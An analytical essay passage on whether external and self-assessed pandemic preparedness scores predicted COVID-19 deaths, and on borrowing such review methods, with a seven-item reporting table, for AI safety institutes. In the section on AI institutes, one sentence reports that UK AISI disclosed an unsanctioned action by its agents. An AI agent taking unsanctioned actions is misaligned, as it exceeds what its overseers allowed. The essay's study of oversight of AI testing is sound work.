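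Outside reviewers seem to give lower scores than countries give themselves. *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 108 Joint External Evaluations (JEEs) in 93 countries with the countries' self-assessments from the same year. On a scale of 0 to 100, where one JEE level equals 20 points, the self-assessments were 13 points higher on average. The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, after WHO had revised both the JEE and the self-assessment tool. Clearer definitions may explain much of the narrowing, but different countries took part in each period, and all the researchers work for WHO.

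### Did the scores predict COVID-19 outcomes?

The pandemic tested the JEE and a rival measure, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index. Two American organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University, created the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. They used public documents to score 195 countries from 0 to 100, and did not ask the countries for consent. The United States came first with 83.5. Early in the pandemic, President Trump cited that rank as a reason not to be alarmed.

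The early results were poor for both measures. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, examined how soon countries detected their first case and how many deaths per million people they had reported by 11 March and 1 July 2020. Higher scores went with somewhat more deaths (correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the JEE). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, neither score significantly predicted deaths by July, although the two scores were closely correlated with each other (0.82). Age was a significant predictor, and each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over went with about 10 percent more deaths. The volume of infected travellers likely to arrive from China explained most of the variation in detection times.

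The JEE was not meant to compare countries, as Haider and colleagues acknowledge. They used the ReadyScore, which other researchers had calculated by averaging the JEE's scores across its 19 areas. If a review publishes numbers, others can therefore use them to make a ranking, even when the review itself avoids one.

The relationship also changed over time. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that index scores in major EU countries and the UK had a correlation of 0.52 with reported deaths per person early in the pandemic. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher scores went with fewer deaths.

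Part of the early paradox arose because better-prepared countries reported a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, which made them look worse. By the end of 2021, countries in the high-income region had reported about 75 percent of their estimated deaths, compared with about 9 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024).

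An earlier reanalysis of 183 countries, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age. Instead of reported deaths, it used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number that would normally have occurred. It then calculated a ratio for each country:

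excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

For example, an invented country might have 10 million people under 65 and 1 million older people. If the American death rates for these groups were 0.1 percent and 2 percent, its expected deaths would be 10,000 and 20,000, or 30,000 in total. With 45,000 excess deaths, its ratio would be 1.5.

The index's correlation with excess mortality was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 after it. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, each 5-point increase in the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

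This is better evidence for the index than the early studies provided, but it depends on the choice of death estimates. The researchers used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they substituted estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. In countries scoring below 40, the Institute's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Three of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped produce the index.

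National wealth may also explain part of the result. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not significant within either group. The index may therefore have reflected how rich and well run a country was more than how prepared it was for an epidemic.

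The JEE has an even weaker record. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* covered 96 countries and found that the scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes, although countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates from other infectious diseases. Outside review may not be at fault, because a team can correctly report that a country has a good laboratory and an emergency plan without knowing whether its leaders will use them.

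### What carries over to AI safety institutes

A ranking would almost certainly run into the counting problem again, because an institute that looks hard for dangerous behaviour will report more of it. Ranking institutes by reported incidents could therefore put the most careful one last. UK AISI disclosed an unsanctioned action by its agents in August 2026, which it might have missed if it had monitored them badly.

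Testing whether a score for institutes predicted anything would also be much harder. With 183 countries, a correlation has to exceed only about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With ten institutes it has to exceed 0.63, so a correlation as strong as the −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found would not be significant. Planting faults in a model would be a more practical check, because it tests each institute directly.

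The JEE's procedure is easier to borrow than its scores. An institute could assess itself, show visiting reviewers the documents that support its claims and receive a short list of improvements. The JEE's distinction between having a capacity and being able to keep it would be especially useful. On a similar scale, UK AISI might score only 3 for testing unreleased models despite its record, because its early access is voluntary and may not last.

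Reviewers would be hard to find, though the workload is manageable. If ten institutes each had ten visitors for one week a year, the visits would take 100 weeks of work. Preparation and writing would double that, which is equivalent to between four and five people working full time. But most people who have tested unreleased frontier models for a government work at UK AISI or the US center, so each institute would depend on the other for its best-qualified reviewers. British reviewers might be lenient with the US center because they need American goodwill to get models. Testers at AI companies also have the skills, but their employers have an interest in what the institutes find.

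WHO's approach of using foreign experts does not remove this conflict when so few countries have such experts. A mixed team would be safer. It could have one reviewer from a partner institute and the others from universities, national measurement laboratories and non-profits such as METR, and each member could publish their ties to the institute and to developers. The team might know less about testing unreleased models, but it would have less reason to soften its criticism.

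Secrecy further limits the choice of reviewers. Foreign reviewers would rarely be allowed to read classified American assessments, and the most likely exceptions are those from Britain, Canada and Australia, whose countries share intelligence with the US. A panel limited to these countries would have no reviewers from Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya or the EU members of the Network. Its public report would have to list which files the reviewers had seen, so that readers could tell a score based on half the evidence from one based on all of it. Scoring institutes from public documents, as the GHS Index does for countries, would avoid the need for clearance but would underrate any institute that worked mainly in secret.

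A review every four or five years would also be too infrequent. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than 1,000-fold in four years, so a good score from the start of the period would be weak evidence of good testing at the end. A yearly review would be more suitable, with an extra one after a major change in staff, access or mandate.

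### A minimum common report

Institutes could start by publishing the same seven items each year, which would be cheaper than a review. The table lists what each item would contain, how an institute could make itself look better, and how others could check.

| Item | What to report | How to game it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by function | Actual spending on testing, research, grants and policy work; outside money listed separately | Charge policy work to testing | Compare with audited accounts and payroll |
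| Technical staff | FTE by task, as a yearly average and on a fixed day; secondees listed separately | Call managers or IT support technical | Compare a random sample of staff with their job descriptions |
| Access | For each model, days before release, state of the safeguards, and any further training or internal data | Describe a brief preview as full access | Ask the developer to confirm dates and terms |
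| Evaluation compute | Tokens used on closed models and computing hours on open ones; donations listed separately | Run needless attempts | Compare usage records with the tests completed |
| Tests | Models, versions and risk areas tested; how many before release; how many published | Split one test into several | Use a common unit and let an auditor sample the files |
| Joint-test results | Scores with their uncertainty, and who ran the model | Skip hard exercises or copy a partner's result | Collect results before sharing them and list who declined |
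| Powers | Rights to obtain models, act on findings and publish; each use in the past year | List powers that exist only on paper | Cite the law and give the date of last use |

The spending and staff figures could follow the accounting rules governments already use for research, and the joint tests could follow the rules for comparing measurement laboratories.

The access figures are probably the hardest to check. A developer and an institute may both want to describe their cooperation as generous, so the developer's confirmation is useful but not fully independent. Dated access logs would be better evidence. Institutes could protect companies by reporting on each model after its release and leaving out the names of cancelled models.

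Institutes could also have reasons to understate their capacity. Kentikelenis and Seabrooke note that governments use poor results in health assessments to attract attention and good ones to deflect blame. An institute that wanted a larger budget might leave secondees or donated tokens out of its figures. Auditors would need to look for unreported resources as well as exaggerated ones.

Every blank should come with a reason, so that readers do not treat it as a zero.

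A report like this would still allow some firm comparisons. Suppose a third institute, C, scores 4 for resources, 3 for access and 5 for output. A and B each score at least as high on every measure, so no choice of weights could put C ahead of either. A and B remain unranked against each other, because A has more resources and output while B has better access. A government deciding whether to trust a foreign report on biological risks could compare only the relevant entries, such as early access, biology tests and joint results in biology.

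Two institutes could try the form before the whole Network adopted it. Each would fill it in, share its supporting records where secrecy allowed, and try to reproduce the other's figures. If UK AISI counted 12 tests in its partner's records and the partner had counted 40, they would know to fix the definition of a test first.
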